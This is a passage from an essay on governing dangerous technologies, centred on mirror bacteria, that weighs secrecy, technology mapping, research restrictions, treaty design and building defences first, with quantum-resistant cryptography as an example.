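A public campaign against a technology also advertises it. Nielsen compares some dangerous ideas to demons that people in folk tales summon by saying their names. For example, he thinks early warnings about AI inspired several ambitious people to found what are now leading AI companies. A long report on the dangers of mirror bacteria could also interest someone who wants a weapon.

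This objection comes late for mirror bacteria, because scientists had warned about mirror life in *Science* in 1992 and public funders had since paid people to work towards it. Silence would mainly have kept well-meaning researchers from learning of the danger. RAND also thinks secrecy is infeasible because the materials and skills are available around the world. Szilard's campaign shows how a single refusal can end a voluntary pact of silence. The argument for keeping quiet is stronger when few people have had the idea and nobody is about to discover it by accident.

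In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković makes the appealing proposal that researchers map the space of possible technologies, showing which depend on which, so that people can identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. Bostrom had called giving up technologies "exceedingly unpromising" as a general policy. Ćirković replies that repairing a car also looks hopeless to anyone who doesn't know how the parts fit together, but is routine for a mechanic. But a mechanic has seen many broken cars, and nobody has similar experience with technologies that don't exist. A good map would also help people looking for a weapon as much as people trying to avoid one.

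Restrictions can also hinder legitimate research. Decades of laws against recreational drugs have not prevented their production and use, but Sandberg thinks they drastically reduced scientific research into them. The new American policy carries a related risk because it covers much more than mirror life. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious-disease experts argue that the policy's limits on research with natural germs could weaken preparations for outbreaks. If a later government agrees and scraps the policy, it could also scrap the restriction on mirror organisms, which hardly anyone opposes. Restricting mirror organisms under a separate rule would be safer.

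Finally, people who write rules early may aim them at the wrong design. A treaty on molecular manufacturing based on Drexler's 1986 book would probably have concentrated on tiny self-copying assemblers, but by 1992 he was proposing a desktop factory. The weather convention has a similar gap because it forbids only hostile uses. A country that cooled the planet for its own benefit and disrupted its neighbours' rains could claim a peaceful purpose. Adamala and colleagues sensibly asked for regular reviews as new routes to mirror life appear, though each review also gives people a chance to weaken the rule.

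### Building the defences first

People can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The principle is useful even to someone who accepts the technological completion conjecture, because a technology that is certain to arrive does less harm if the defence already exists. Sandberg puts more hope in speeding up protective technologies than in slowing dangerous ones, because his survey of bans was discouraging. He counts a technology as protective if it makes a dangerous one safer, defends against it, or replaces it. He suggests that the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that Europeans brought if vaccines had come before long ocean voyages.

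Ciphers designed to resist quantum computers are a good example of building a defence first. Cryptographers can finish them before anyone has a large quantum computer, and each organisation can install them. Messages sent afterwards should be safe even if nobody stops physicists from building the computer.

Mirror bacteria are much harder to defend against. Chemists could make mirror-image antibiotics, and plant breeders might develop resistant crops, but nobody can treat every wild plant and animal. Adamala and colleagues therefore think countermeasures could protect only some people and places. They still support research on detection and immune responses, provided that it doesn't involve making a mirror bacterium or its key components. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, describes a proposed detection method. It might help people contain an escape if they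 were already looking in the right place, but no mirror organism exists to test it on.

People would have less reason to want a mirror bacterium if a replacement let them make mirror drugs cheaply without a living cell. A mirror ribosome might be that replacement, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building the bacterium. Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome. He could accept one if people never put it into a cell, but whoever made the first one could not guarantee that everyone who copied it would do the same.

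Somebody also has to pay for the defences. Nielsen points out that markets undersupply safety because everyone benefits from it whether or not they have paid, and he thinks Bostrom leaves this problem unsolved. One of his suggestions is to tax technologies for the harm they do to others. That could work for AI companies, which have revenue, but mirror bacteria don't exist yet and nobody earns anything from them, so there is nothing to tax. A company that developed a detector for them would have no customers either, so governments and charities would have to pay for protection.
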